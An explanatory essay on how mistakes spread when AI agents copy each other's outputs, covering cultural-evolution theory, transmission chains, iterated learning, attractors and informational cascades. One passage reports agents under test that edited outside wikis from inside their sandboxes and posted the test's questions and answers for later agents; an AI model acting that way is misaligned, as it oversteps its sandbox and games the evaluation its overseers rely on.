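# How errors propagate when AI agents learn from each other's outputs

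## What it means for AI agents to learn from each other, and how it can go wrong

AI agents learn from each other when one agent's output changes what another does. An agent here is an AI model that works on an assigned task and can read and act on other agents' outputs. Most agents today run on large language models, which learn to generate text by training on enormous amounts of it. Models now write a growing share of the text that agents read and that developers use to train new models, so one model's mistake can end up in the work of many others.

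The field of cultural evolution studies how beliefs, techniques, turns of phrase and other information spread and change as people learn from each other. The encyclopedia entry *Cultural Evolution* (Mesoudi, 2024) dates the modern theory to the 1980s, when two books gave it a mathematical framework. *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) proposes a research programme that applies the theory to AI, though it describes its conjectures as tentative. It defines culture as information that can affect behaviour and that individuals acquire from others. The programme examines how machines alter the three processes by which culture evolves: variation (different versions exist), transmission (individuals pass them on) and selection (some versions spread more than others). Its open problems include how to measure whether a model, or a whole ecosystem of models, is becoming more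 uniform, and how much diversity is healthy.

### Two channels

Information passes between AI systems in two ways. In the first, an agent reads another's output while working on a task. Suppose a coding agent opens a shared notes file in which another agent has written that the login test fails because of an old database driver. The coding agent replaces the driver and moves on without running the test. If the note was wrong, the mistake is now in the code as well as the notes.

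The other way agents learn from each other is through training. Suppose a company wants a small, cheap model to answer questions about tax forms. It has a larger model write fifty thousand answers and trains the small one on them. Training data produced by a model is called synthetic data. If the larger model had a filing deadline wrong, the small one will tend to give the same wrong date. Training spreads that information across the small model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so nobody can remove the error by deleting a line from a file.

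One case of the first channel came in early summer 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing found that a few small German wikis accepted edits from inside their sandboxes. They made about fifteen thousand edits. The test gave each agent a series of timed questions, and agents that had got further wrote down the questions and their answers so that others on the same test could prepare. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed the complete record in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*. Nobody had asked these agents to cooperate, but in many other systems agents are designed to. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the examples of Grok 4 Heavy, in which several agents work on one task in parallel, and Claude Research, which coordinates several instances of one model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging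 multiagent systems* (2026) raises the possibility that agents will come to interact with each other more than people do. Brinkmann and colleagues thought it inevitable that future models would be trained on a mixture of human and machine writing.

### Finding out and copying

Individual learning means finding something out directly, by testing, measuring or looking it up at the source. Social learning means getting information from what others say, do or write. The coding agent above learned socially, but it could have learned individually by running the test.

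*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separates individual learning from social learning. Five instances of one model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions. Each agent could query each function a limited number of times. In one condition it could also use a shared message board, though its instructions did not tell it to. When agents had eight queries per function and all worked on the same eight functions, Google's Argon 4 scored 0.629 without the board and 0.943 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and always guessing the average earns 0.5. Two OpenAI models, Sol and Astra, gained about 0.11 and 0.10. The other ten of the thirteen models gained little or nothing. Some never posted. In most runs of Anthropic's Fable, agents looked at an empty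 board, solved the problem alone and then posted a summary, which often no other agent read. So copying can be very valuable, but giving agents a shared channel does not guarantee that they will exchange anything useful.

Whether copying helps depends on the transmission rule, which determines whether, when, what and from whom a learner copies. *Social Learning Strategies* (Kendal, Boogert and colleagues, 2018) reviews evidence that people and other animals are selective in all these respects. Kevin Laland had in 2004 sorted such rules into those about when to copy, such as when the learner is uncertain or when finding out for itself takes a lot of effort or carries risk, and those about whom to copy. Mathematical models of several of these rules go back to Boyd and Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985).

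Three departures from random copying matter most for what follows. Researchers call them biases in the statistical sense, with no suggestion that they are faults:

- Conformist bias is adopting the most common option with a probability higher than its share of the population. If 70% of agents use a method, a conformist learner adopts it more than 70% of the time.
- Payoff bias is preferring to copy whoever, or whatever, appears to score best.
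- Content bias is a tendency to keep, drop or alter information because of what it says. People, for instance, pass on emotionally charged stories more readily than dull ones.

### Accuracy and agreement

Agents can come to agree with each other without becoming more accurate, and it's easy to mistake their agreement for accuracy. Suppose ten agents have each answered a yes-or-no question, and six are right. If all ten then adopt the answer of one agent picked at random, the whole group will be right with probability 0.6 and wrong with probability 0.4. Expected accuracy stays at 60%, while agreement, the share of agents giving the most common answer, rises from 60% to 100%.

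However, copying has made the majority vote less reliable, though the average doesn't show this. Before the copying, a majority vote among the ten agents would have produced the right answer. Afterwards, it does so only 60% of the time. The vote is unanimous whether it is right or wrong, so the agreement reflects one agent's opinion, not ten independent confirmations.

Having everybody copy the same agent is an extreme arrangement. In the standard model of unbiased copying, which Mesoudi simulates in the tutorial *Model 1*, each of *N* agents independently picks a member of the previous round at random and takes over its answer. A new agent is right exactly when the agent it copied was right. If *p* is the share of right answers now and *p*′ the expected share after one round, then

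*p*′ = *p*.

Random copying doesn't change a population's accuracy on average, but it does reduce disagreement. In a group of *N* agents, two agents can differ after a round only if they copied different agents, which happens with probability 1 − 1/*N*, and those two already differed. The chance that two agents disagree is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/*N* each round. It halves in about seven rounds in a group of ten, about 69 in a group of a hundred, and nearly 7,000 in a group of ten thousand. This fits Mesoudi's simulations over 200 rounds, in which populations of 100 sometimes become unanimous and populations of 10,000 hardly change. Because the expected share of right answers stays the same, ten agents that start with six right answers will end up all right with probability 0.6 and all wrong with probability 0.4.

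Average accuracy is a poor way to detect these effects. Mesoudi's *Model 5* illustrates the general problem by simulating 1,000 agents that start evenly split between two options. Whether the agents copy at random or always follow the majority of a small sample, the share holding each option stays near one half when averaged over many runs. Single runs also stay near one half under random copying, but when agents always follow the majority, all agents in a run end up with the same option.

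The wiki agents came close to unbiased copying. De Marzo and colleagues found that an agent's probability of choosing an option was close to that option's share of what the agent could see. A page that filled a fifth of the list of recent edits attracted about a fifth of the newcomers. For usernames, a model that included only copying from the last thirty names and a 7% rate of invention produced 252 distinct name pieces, compared with 256 in the record.

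The fit was not perfect, and the misfit is instructive. Some agents wrote a form that was nowhere on the page, because it was their habit. If *a* is the probability of writing form A when only form B is in view, *b* the reverse, and *ρ* the visible share of A, then the probability of writing A is

*a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*ρ*.

Setting this equal to *ρ* gives the share at which the population settles, *a*/(*a* + *b*), which depends only on the agents' habits. The sum *a* + *b* determines how strongly those habits move the population toward that share. It averaged 0.28 for typographic choices such as capitalization, and 0.09 for terms the agents had coined on the wiki. A shared habit can therefore repair a copying error if the habit happens to be correct, and can undo a correction if it isn't. For newly coined content, habits do little to offset the influence of the earliest writers.

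The logs record what was visible to an agent, but not what it actually read. More importantly, choices such as a username or a capital letter have no right answer. The wiki record is therefore good evidence of how these agents copy, but provides little evidence of how much copying reduced their accuracy.

### Four ways for copied information to be wrong

Copied information can go missing, arrive distorted, be a mistake to adopt in the first place, or be out of date.

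Loss of information is the simplest way this can go wrong. An agent summarises a long log but leaves out the one line reporting that a test never ran, and every agent that reads the summary sees a clean result. Information can also be kept but become hard to reach. At the end of the wiki episode, 88% of the pages had no link leading to them. Agents found pages through the list of recent edits or by guessing a name, so pages no longer on the list were very hard to find. Loss also occurs in training. In model collapse, each model in a series is trained on the output of earlier ones, and rare content disappears first.

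Distortion means the information arrives changed. In *Model 2*, Mesoudi distinguishes random changes from changes that lean in one direction. Someone who compares separate copies can often spot random slips because they tend to differ, whereas slips in the same direction look like confirmation. Brinkmann and colleagues note that the effects of a bias tend to grow with repeated transmission. Their example is the assumption many language models make about whether a nurse or a doctor is a man or a woman. A model can introduce this assumption when it polishes someone's draft, and the next model may be trained on the polished draft.

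Wrong adoption can happen even when the copy is perfect, because the source may have been mistaken or may have been right about a different problem. In the experiment with hidden functions, one Sol agent received a proposal to pool observations, replied that its values did not match the other agent's, and finished alone. The two had no functions in common, so the other agent's data, though accurate, would have made its answers wrong. Payoff bias can also lead to wrong adoption. In Mesoudi's *Model 4*, learners copy everything about a high scorer, so a trait that contributes nothing to the score spreads almost as far as the trait that raises it. An agent that copies the best-performing agent's whole configuration can likewise pick up settings that don't help. In an informational cascade, agents follow their predecessors whatever their own evidence suggests, so a single wrong adoption can spread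 to all of them.

Information that was correct when written can become outdated, as when prices or software versions change. Agents typically wrote on a wiki page for about an hour, and the page then stayed readable for days with no author left to update it. The fewer agents recheck a stale claim, the longer it survives. This contributes to Rogers' paradox, the finding that copying can spread through a population without making it better off on average.

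These failures call for different checks. Comparing a copy with its original reveals loss and distortion, but not claims that were wrong in the original or have since become outdated. To find those, someone has to check the claims against the world again. Improving copying fidelity, the probability that a piece of information survives one act of copying unchanged, does not help with these errors.

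### How far the comparison with human culture goes

Some evidence supports borrowing the theory. De Marzo and colleagues point out that the copying model that fits the agents' usernames also describes the turnover of human first names. Eichhorn and colleagues tested two predictions from research on people and animals. One was that agents should exchange more when they share tasks. They varied the task overlap for four communicating models, and all four posted more when tasks overlapped. Before they first read a peer's message, Sol agents with sixteen queries per function posted about as much with no overlap (3.4 posts per run) as with full overlap (3.6). After that, they posted 7.7 times per run with no overlap and 31.8 times with full overlap, which suggests that they kept posting once they saw that the messages were relevant.

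The other prediction, that agents with fewer queries should have more reason to turn to others, was less well supported. Two of the models did post more when queries were scarce, but Sol and Astra posted most at the middling budgets of eight and sixteen. They also gained little at a budget of four, where they had the most room to improve. Every agent in a group had the same budget, so an agent short of queries had peers who were also short and had less to offer. It's hard to say whether the theory failed here or the experiment didn't isolate the effect it predicts.

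Learning among AI agents differs from human social learning in several ways. People copy imperfectly, and much of the theory of social learning concerns how this affects a tradition. Agents can copy a text exactly any number of times, which also preserves any mistakes in it. Among agents, loss and distortion come mostly from the steps where an agent summarises, rewrites or selects.

Agents in a group are often instances of a single model, so they share the same training and habits, whereas people bring different histories to a question. This similarity may make it easier for the agents to settle on a format and harder for any of them to notice a shared error. Every group in the hidden-function experiment consisted of instances of one model, so the results don't show how mixed groups would behave. The wiki population was also unusual because none of its members remembered how things were done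 before, as someone in a human group usually does. Each agent ran for about an hour and kept no memory from one run to the next.

Machines can also do far more individual learning than any person. Brinkmann and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, which played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in three days and reached superhuman strength without any human games to copy. An agent may have little need to copy others when a task has an easy and reliable test, as Go does. For reasons like these, *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes generative agents as a "partly alien coordinating substrate" for human social life.

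Training is probably the worst fit for the comparison with human imitation. A person can watch one teacher, pick up one skill and drop it the next day if it doesn't work. A model in training takes in a huge body of text at once, and the developers who assemble the data, rather than the model, largely choose what it copies. Someone who finds a wrong claim in a shared file can correct it in a minute, but removing the claim from a model's weights usually takes further training, and any other model that has meanwhile learned from the first one's output may still have it.

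## What happens to a claim passed from agent to agent

In a transmission chain, each agent receives only what the previous one produced, as in the children's game of telephone. Psychologists have studied such chains since Frederic Bartlett's work on memory in 1932. AI agents form them whenever one agent summarises its work for a second, which then briefs a third. Most real systems have more connections, but the effect of repeated copying on a single claim is easiest to see in a chain.

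### Random errors

Suppose an agent correctly reports that a test passed, and other agents relay the report. At each link in the chain there is a probability *e* that "passed" becomes "failed" or "failed" becomes "passed". If *p*ₙ is the probability that the report is right after *n* links, then

*p*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *e*)*p*ₙ + *e*(1 − *p*ₙ),

because a report is right if it was right and stayed the same, or if it was wrong and flipped back. Subtracting 1/2 from both sides shows that each link multiplies the distance from 1/2 by 1 − 2*e*. The first report was certainly right, so

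*p*ₙ = 1/2 + 1/2(1 − 2*e*)ⁿ.

If each agent in a chain has an independent 5% chance of reversing a true-or-false claim, the probability that the report is right after ten links is (1 + 0.9¹⁰)/2, or about 67%. After twenty links it is about 56%, barely better than a coin toss. With an error rate of 1%, the probability after ten links is about 91%.

That 67% includes reports that flipped an even number of times and so ended up correct by luck. The chance that no link changed the report at all is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. A file name or a sum of money has many possible wrong values, so a second error will rarely restore the original, and 60% is the better estimate for such claims.

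Random errors are fairly easy to correct if agents pass the same claim down several independent chains. With five chains of ten links each, the majority answer is right about 80% of the time, and adding more chains brings that figure closer to 100%.

### Chains that correct themselves

The formula assumes that a wrong report becomes right only by accident. Suppose instead that each agent puts a wrong claim right with probability *c* and spoils a right one with probability *e*. The chain then settles at an accuracy of

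*c*/(*c* + *e*),

and each link multiplies the remaining distance from that level by 1 − *c* − *e*. This is the same algebra that gave the share at which the wiki agents' habits settled. With *c* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.05, the chain ends at 80% whether the first agent was right or wrong. A chain that starts below that level improves as it goes.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, looked for this kind of improvement in chains of language models. Hallucination is fluent output that contains false or unsupported claims. The researchers ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. The models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. Each agent read the original prompt and all the earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer.

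To measure propagation, the researchers split every answer into single claims and scored each from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims that looked less well supported. The score depended on both how the claim compared with a list of reference facts and how a model acting as judge rated it. An answer's hallucination score is the average of its claims' scores, and the amplification factor is the last answer's score divided by the first's. A factor above 1 would mean that claims in the last answer looked less well supported, on average, than those in the first.

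In the two-agent chains, the score fell from 0.413 to 0.345, a factor of 0.84, and in the three-agent chains it fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a factor of 0.64. Jamshidi and colleagues also matched claims from one answer to the next and classed 35% as corrected, 19% as weakened, 21% as hallucinations that persisted, and only 7% as hallucinations that got worse.

However, factual accuracy also fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. About 11% of claims disappeared between one answer and the next, and almost 4% were sound claims that a later agent damaged or needlessly removed. Some of this pruning improves the score, because a claim with no close match among the reference facts counts as unsupported even if it is true. A single agent that could retrieve outside documents was more accurate than the full chain in both of the paper's comparisons, at 0.798 and 0.815, though its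 hallucination score was higher.

The score might also have fallen simply because LLaMA hallucinates less, rather than because of the chain. It seems that GPT-5.3 always answered first and LLaMA always answered third, since their average scores exactly match the averages of all the first and third answers, respectively. A further test of all six orders helps to separate the two explanations. Chains that ended with LLaMA finished at 0.263 and 0.271, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 had scored 0.418 when it answered first, so reading the other answers probably did help, by about 0.08 or 0.09, but the choice of final model mattered nearly as much.

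These chains also differ from the telephone game in that every agent saw the original question, and the questions were about subjects that came up many times in all three models' training data. An agent could use what it had already learned to correct a mistake about photosynthesis, but not a mistaken report about whether a particular test passed last night.

### Errors that lean one way

Random errors go in either direction equally often, whereas systematic distortion goes one way more often than the other. Suppose agents summarising a finding drop the word "possibly" 6% of the time, and add it to a summary that lacks it only 1% of the time. In the long run, 6/7 of the summaries, or about 86%, will state the finding without the hedge, whether or not the hedge was warranted.

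Separate chains no longer help here. If the original finding did include "possibly", a single chain still has the word after twenty links 34% of the time, but a majority of five such chains has it only 23% of the time. Someone who compares the five summaries and picks the most common version therefore does worse than someone who reads one at random.

### Convergence to the prior

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) showed that rational learning is enough to produce a systematic bias. In the paper's model, each learner sees data from the previous learner, such as a set of sentences, chooses a hypothesis about what produced them, such as a language, and then produces new data for the next learner. Each learner starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with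 the data to give a posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the data.

The result depends on how learners choose a hypothesis from their posterior. If they sample, a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 70% has a 70% chance of being adopted. Under sampling, as the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's prior probability, regardless of what the first learner saw.

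The proof is short. Suppose that at some point in the chain, the probability that a learner holds hypothesis *h* is already the prior, *P*(*h*). The data *d* that the learner produces then have probability *P*(*d*), the average of *P*(*d*|*h*) over the prior. The next learner adopts *h* with probability

Σ *P*(*h*|*d*)*P*(*d*) = Σ *P*(*d*|*h*)*P*(*h*) = *P*(*h*),

where the sums run over all possible data. The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all possible data under *h* add up to 1. The prior therefore reproduces itself, and under mild conditions the chain ends up there from any starting point. Intuitively, the original evidence enters the chain once, while the prior affects the outcome at every link.

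This can happen quickly. Suppose agents are passing on the cause of an outage, which was either a configuration change (A) or a hardware fault (B). Each agent starts with a prior of 0.8 for A. With probability 0.9, an agent's message to the next names the cause it believes in; otherwise, the message names the other cause.

An agent that receives the message "A" assigns A a posterior probability of 0.72/(0.72 + 0.02), or 97%. One that receives "B" assigns A a posterior probability of 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31%, leaving 69% for B. Combining these posteriors with the message probabilities, belief moves from B to A with probability 0.374 per link, and from A to B with probability 0.094. The long-run share for A is therefore 0.374/(0.374 + 0.094), or 0.8, which matches the theorem.

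The table shows the chance that an agent has the right answer when the first agent knew the true cause. The last column covers agents that always pick the most likely hypothesis.

| Links | Sampling, A is true | Sampling, B is true | Picking the likeliest, A or B is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 63% | 90% |
| 2 | 86% | 43% | 82% |
| 3 | 83% | 32% | 76% |
| 5 | 81% | 23% | 66% |
| 10 | 80% | 20% | 55% |

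A true report of a hardware fault is thus more likely than not to be lost after two links, even if the prior is accurate. If 80% of outages do come from configuration changes, a long chain will be right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, but an agent that ignored every message and always answered "configuration change" would be right 80% of the time. The agents correctly treat each message as evidence of what the sender believed, but a sender far from the source has little information except its prior.

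More accurate messages delay this, but the chain still ends at 0.8. If messages are 99% accurate, the influence of the original evidence halves after about eleven links, compared with about one link at 90%.

The outcome is different if each agent picks the most likely hypothesis. With a message accuracy of 0.9, an agent that receives "B" finds B more likely than A (69% against 31%), so it adopts B. It also adopts A when it receives "A", so the prior has no influence, and the chain moves towards 50% according to the random-error formula with *e* = 0.1. If messages are only 70% accurate, an agent that receives "B" gives A a posterior of 63%, so it chooses A regardless of the message. The true report of a hardware fault disappears at the first link and never comes back. The outcome switches when message accuracy equals the prior probability of A, here 0.8. Griffiths and Kalish also found that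 for learners of this sort the result depends on both the prior and the amount of information passed between them.

There is good evidence that people behave roughly as the theory predicts. *Iterated Learning* (2007) reports an experiment in which people learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers, and over time their answers converged to the learners' own biases. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) says these people arrived at a straight, rising line within one to four generations, whatever relationship the first person had seen. It also cites later work that found similar dynamics in non-Bayesian learners, which suggests that the effect needs only imperfect learning followed by imperfect reproduction.

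Researchers have since used the theorem to measure what language models assume before they see any data. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) does this by running chains of models. The method works as intended only if a model's answers behave like samples from a posterior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines that condition by comparing random and deterministic patterns of choice in a task about estimating proportions.

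The theorem assumes that every learner has the same prior and gets no evidence except the previous learner's output. Instances of a single model have nearly the same prior. For textbook facts, convergence towards that prior corrects mistakes, because what a model learned in training is usually right. Convergence is most dangerous for surprising local facts, such as an unusual cause for an outage, which are often the reason for sending a report.

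### Attractors and content bias

The Bayesian account predicts where a chain should end if the learners' priors are known. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) instead measured how texts changed along the chain. They looked for attractors, forms that copied content drifts towards regardless of how it started. They note that this approach avoids assuming that language models have priors in the way people do.

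The experiment used six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. Every agent in a chain was the same model and had the same instruction, which was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. There were 20 starting texts, five runs for each combination and 50 steps in each chain, which makes 1,800 chains in all. At every step, software measured four properties:

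- toxicity, the probability that a text is rude or disrespectful, from 0 to 1
- positivity, from −1 to 1
- difficulty, roughly the years of schooling a reader needs
- length in characters

To locate an attractor, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial value:

final = *I* + *s* × initial.

If *s* lies between −1 and 1, repeating the process brings the property closer to the attractor, which is at *I*/(1 − *s*) and has a strength of 1 − *s*. For example, if *I* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.4 for positivity, the attractor is at 0.5 and has a strength of 0.6. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 would finish at 0.1, and a cheerful one that starts at 0.9 would finish at 0.66.

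Toxicity had the strongest attractor of the four properties and quickly fell to nearly zero. The other properties depended more on the model. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B tended to make texts shorter, while Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4o-mini tended to make them longer. The instruction also had a large effect. "Continue" produced the strongest attraction, followed by "take inspiration" and then "rephrase". This fits the Bayesian picture, in which the prior determines more of the outcome when the message constrains the learner less. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, strengthened attraction for the two narrower instructions but not for "continue".

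Testing only single outputs can lead a developer to choose the wrong model for a long chain. In one comparison, where models had to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine.

Perez and colleagues found an attractor in every combination of model, instruction and property. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because noise in measuring the starting text will by itself flatten the fitted line and create an apparent pull. A straight line also allows for only one attractor, yet the positivity of texts from both Llama models settled around two separate values. The large differences across properties and across instructions are harder to attribute to these limits, and they held up with 100 starting texts and with reworded prompts.

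None of the four measures checks facts, and a text can become less toxic without becoming less accurate. But making the language milder can also remove facts. If a complaint quotes a threat that someone received, a chain that softens the language may introduce a content bias by dropping the threat, and with it the reason for the complaint.

Earlier work had found content biases in language models. Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) note in *Searching for Structure* that Acerbi and Stubbersfield ran chains of GPT-3.5 in 2023 and found biases like those of people. Perez and colleagues list these as biases concerning gender stereotypes, positive and negative content, and information about social life, threats and biology. They also mention a 2023 study by Chuang and colleagues, which found that the models, unlike people, tended strongly towards factual information. A content bias can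 therefore improve accuracy, at least on questions where the model knows the facts.

Claims also drift towards whatever is easy to learn. Kouwenhoven and colleagues had pairs of Llama 3 70B agents use made-up words to describe sets of coloured shapes, then passed the resulting languages on to new agents. Transmission made the languages easier to learn, but some became degenerate, meaning that the same word stood for different things. A status report can lose distinctions in the same way if "passed", "skipped" and "not run" all become "no failures".

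### How facts decay

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured how factually accurate English documents remained after models translated them into another language and back, up to a hundred times. The documents were passages of 100 to 200 words from news articles, book summaries and film scripts. A judge model broke each version into individual statements and checked them against the original to calculate the share that were still correct.

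In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell from the lorry and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After the story had been translated into Thai and back ten times, it had a bus being fined $50,000 because of a large rock. After a hundred round trips, a small car received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock that caused an explosion. The number 50,000 was still there, but it now referred to compensation instead of the car's value, so a check that only looked for the number would have missed the error.

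In the news articles, facts decayed four to five times as fast through Thai as through French for both main models. Mohamed and colleagues suggest this is because the models were trained on less Thai. When each round went through French, Thai, Chinese and German before returning to English, only 5% of the statements were still correct after ten rounds, or fifty translations. With so few left, the share fell only slightly further, to 4% after a hundred rounds.

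Mixing two models in a chain did not reliably protect the text. When the other language was French, Llama and Mistral together did slightly worse than either alone. With Thai, the mixture did better than Mistral but worse than Llama. These results are roughly what one would expect if the weaker model damages a text and the stronger one cannot restore what was lost.

Temperature had a clearer effect. Near zero, Llama lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then almost none. If a model always translates the same text the same way, then once it reproduces a text exactly, it will do so in every later round. This stops further decay but preserves any mistakes from the first two rounds. At a temperature of 1, accuracy kept falling throughout. Telling the model not to add, omit or modify any details also helped.

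These models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and current agents are far better at translation, so the rates of decay are weak evidence about agents in use today. The observation that the rate depends on the step itself and on how much freedom the instruction leaves probably holds more widely, because Perez and colleagues found something similar with different tasks and measures.

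### Changing which judgments people see

In *Bias amplification in experimental social networks is reduced by resampling*, Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2022) tested whether a group whose members share a bias will always amplify it. Participants saw 100 blue and green dots for one second and judged which colour was more common. Everyone earned money for correct answers, and some also earned a bonus for each dot of one colour, whatever they answered. The bonus gave them no reason to change their answers, but it tended to make them see more of that colour.

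Participants took part in eight successive waves of eight people. In the social conditions, each person first saw how many members of the previous wave had chosen each colour. Hardy and colleagues modelled the log-odds of answering "green" as

*α*(*k* − *n*/2) + *γ* + *β*,

where *k* of the *n* people in the previous wave chose green, *α* is the weight of each of their votes, *γ* is the evidence from the dots, and *β* is the participant's bias. Because *γ* and *β* enter the formula in the same way, passing judgments along amplifies both. The model therefore predicts that people in a network will be more accurate and more biased at the same time.

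The first experiment, with 2,400 participants, found this. People with a colour bonus chose the bonus colour 56.2% of the time when working alone and 61.8% of the time in networks. Their accuracy was also higher in networks, at 64.6% compared with 60.8%. People without a bonus were also more accurate in networks, at 65.4% compared with 60.4%, but showed no increase in bias.

Hardy and colleagues then changed which judgments people saw. Their method weights each judgment by the probability that an unbiased person would make it, divided by the probability that this person would. Suppose eight people each have a 60% chance of answering "green" where unbiased people would have a 50% chance. A "green" answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.6 (0.83), and a "blue" answer gets 0.5/0.4 (1.25). If six of them answered "green" and two "blue", the weighted share of "blue" is a third instead of a quarter. People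 in the next wave see judgments drawn at random according to these weights.

In the second experiment, with 2,464 participants, people chose their bonus colour 54.0% of the time when working alone, 56.7% in ordinary networks and 54.5% in networks with resampling. Their accuracy was 57.4% alone, 63.0% in ordinary networks and 62.1% with resampling, and the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of network was not statistically significant. Resampling removed most of the extra bias and kept most of the gain in accuracy, although the algorithm never had access to the right answers.

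The resampling method requires a standard for unbiased judgment. Hardy and colleagues had paid equal numbers of participants for blue and for green, so they could assume that the average bias was zero. The need for a standard is a serious obstacle to using the method with AI agents. If every agent is an instance of one model and has the same bias, the group's average has that bias too, and resampling towards it does not correct the bias. The standard would have to come from elsewhere, such as people, measurements or models with different biases.

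### Chains that gain knowledge

In some chains, knowledge grows as it passes from one member to the next. Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, arranged 80 people into ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games, with two lives per game, and then wrote a message to the next player. Players had to work out the rules for themselves, such as that one block was a key or that a box pushed into a corner would get stuck.

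The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more on average, with fewer key presses per level. In most games, a chain reached the same level as people who played alone with unlimited lives, and took about as many lives to get there. The median message grew from two sentences in the first generation to six in the eighth.

This is consistent with the theory, because every player also played the game and so added new evidence from the world, which Griffiths and Kalish's learners never received. Even occasional checks make the simple chain from the start of this section much more accurate. If one agent in ten looks up the answer at the source and the rest copy with a 5% error rate, accuracy settles at 76% instead of 50%.

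The way players wrote their messages also helped. The text box already contained the previous player's message, so any text a player didn't change reached the next player word for word. About 80% of the edits were additions, and players who had done well made more changes than those who had done badly. When a player failed at the first level, the old advice usually stayed in the message, and the next player could often finish the game. Players also earned a bonus that depended on how well the next player did. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these features contributed.

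Language models do less well in a similar set-up. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. An agent told nothing would fail, and one given the rules in 300 characters would almost always succeed. Liu compared a single agent that played eight lives and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one life each, passing a note of at most 300 characters to the next agent. The chains improved, but for all six models they learned more slowly than the single agent. For four of the models, including the two strongest, the eighth agent in a chain did about as well as the single agent on its fourth life.

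Liu also checked every note against the true rules. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a fact that was right in one note was still right in the next 89% of the time, and a fact missing from one note turned up in the next 14% of the time. Putting *c* = 0.14 and *e* = 0.11 into the formula for chains that correct themselves gives a long-run level of 56%, while the notes levelled off at about 50% of the rules. The chains kept most correct facts but were slow to add new ones, because many rules only become apparent after several lives and each writer had seen only one.

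Liu then let the writer of each note read the full record of earlier lives, but kept the 300-character limit. On the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol had lost the most, its average score rose from 1.65 to 3.47 out of 5, compared with 4.24 for the single agent. Picking the worst worlds probably exaggerates the benefit, but the change still recovered about 60% of the loss across all 56 worlds. Most of the loss therefore came from summarizing summaries rather than from the length limit.

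Asking for better notes did much less. Instructions to revise the inherited note, as the human players had done, raised the score on those ten worlds only from 1.65 to 1.98. Allowing 1,500 characters instead of 300 raised it to 3.83, probably because a longer note has room for observations that the writer cannot yet explain. The worlds are small and artificial, so the effects may differ in size in real projects. But many agent systems repeatedly rewrite a running summary from its previous version, and Liu recommends that they store the raw record and write each new summary from that.

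## When early choices override later evidence

In many systems, an agent can see what every earlier agent chose, unlike in a transmission chain. Suppose ten review agents decide in turn whether a software patch is safe to release. Each runs a few tests of its own, then posts "safe" or "unsafe" where the others can read it. The first two post "safe". The third agent's tests fail, but it reasons that two agents are more likely to be right than one, so it posts "safe" too. The fourth agent sees three "safe" posts and no sign of the failed tests.

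If the remaining agents reason like the third, then from the third vote on, no agent's own tests affect what it posts. This is called an informational cascade. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) used the idea to explain why large groups of people settle on one behaviour and then suddenly abandon it. The economist Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year.

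### Cascades, herds and popularity

*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), defines a herd as forming when all agents behave alike from some point on. A herd can form without a cascade. For example, if every review agent's tests fail, each agent will post "unsafe" based on its own evidence.

The votes alone don't show which of the two has happened. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Kariv (2004) therefore asked participants what they believed as well as what they chose. With AI agents, a developer can check more directly by running the same agent twice with the same voting history but opposite test results. If the agent votes the same way both times, it is in a cascade.

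People also follow a crowd because they enjoy agreeing, because others punish dissent, or because a choice becomes more useful as more people make it, as with a file format. These pressures grow with the size of the crowd. The agents in the cascade model face none of them. They try only to be right, and their reasons for following don't get stronger as more agents join. They don't need a conformist bias to follow the crowd, since they weigh the evidence behind the votes as well as they can.

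### How two choices can settle the matter

In the simplest version of the model, a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely at the start. Each agent receives a private signal, a piece of evidence that no other agent sees. The signal points to the right answer with probability *p* > 1/2, independently of the other agents' signals. The agents choose in a fixed order. They see all earlier choices but not the signals behind them, and they apply Bayes' rule correctly. Because all signals are equally strong, an agent only has to count how many point each way.

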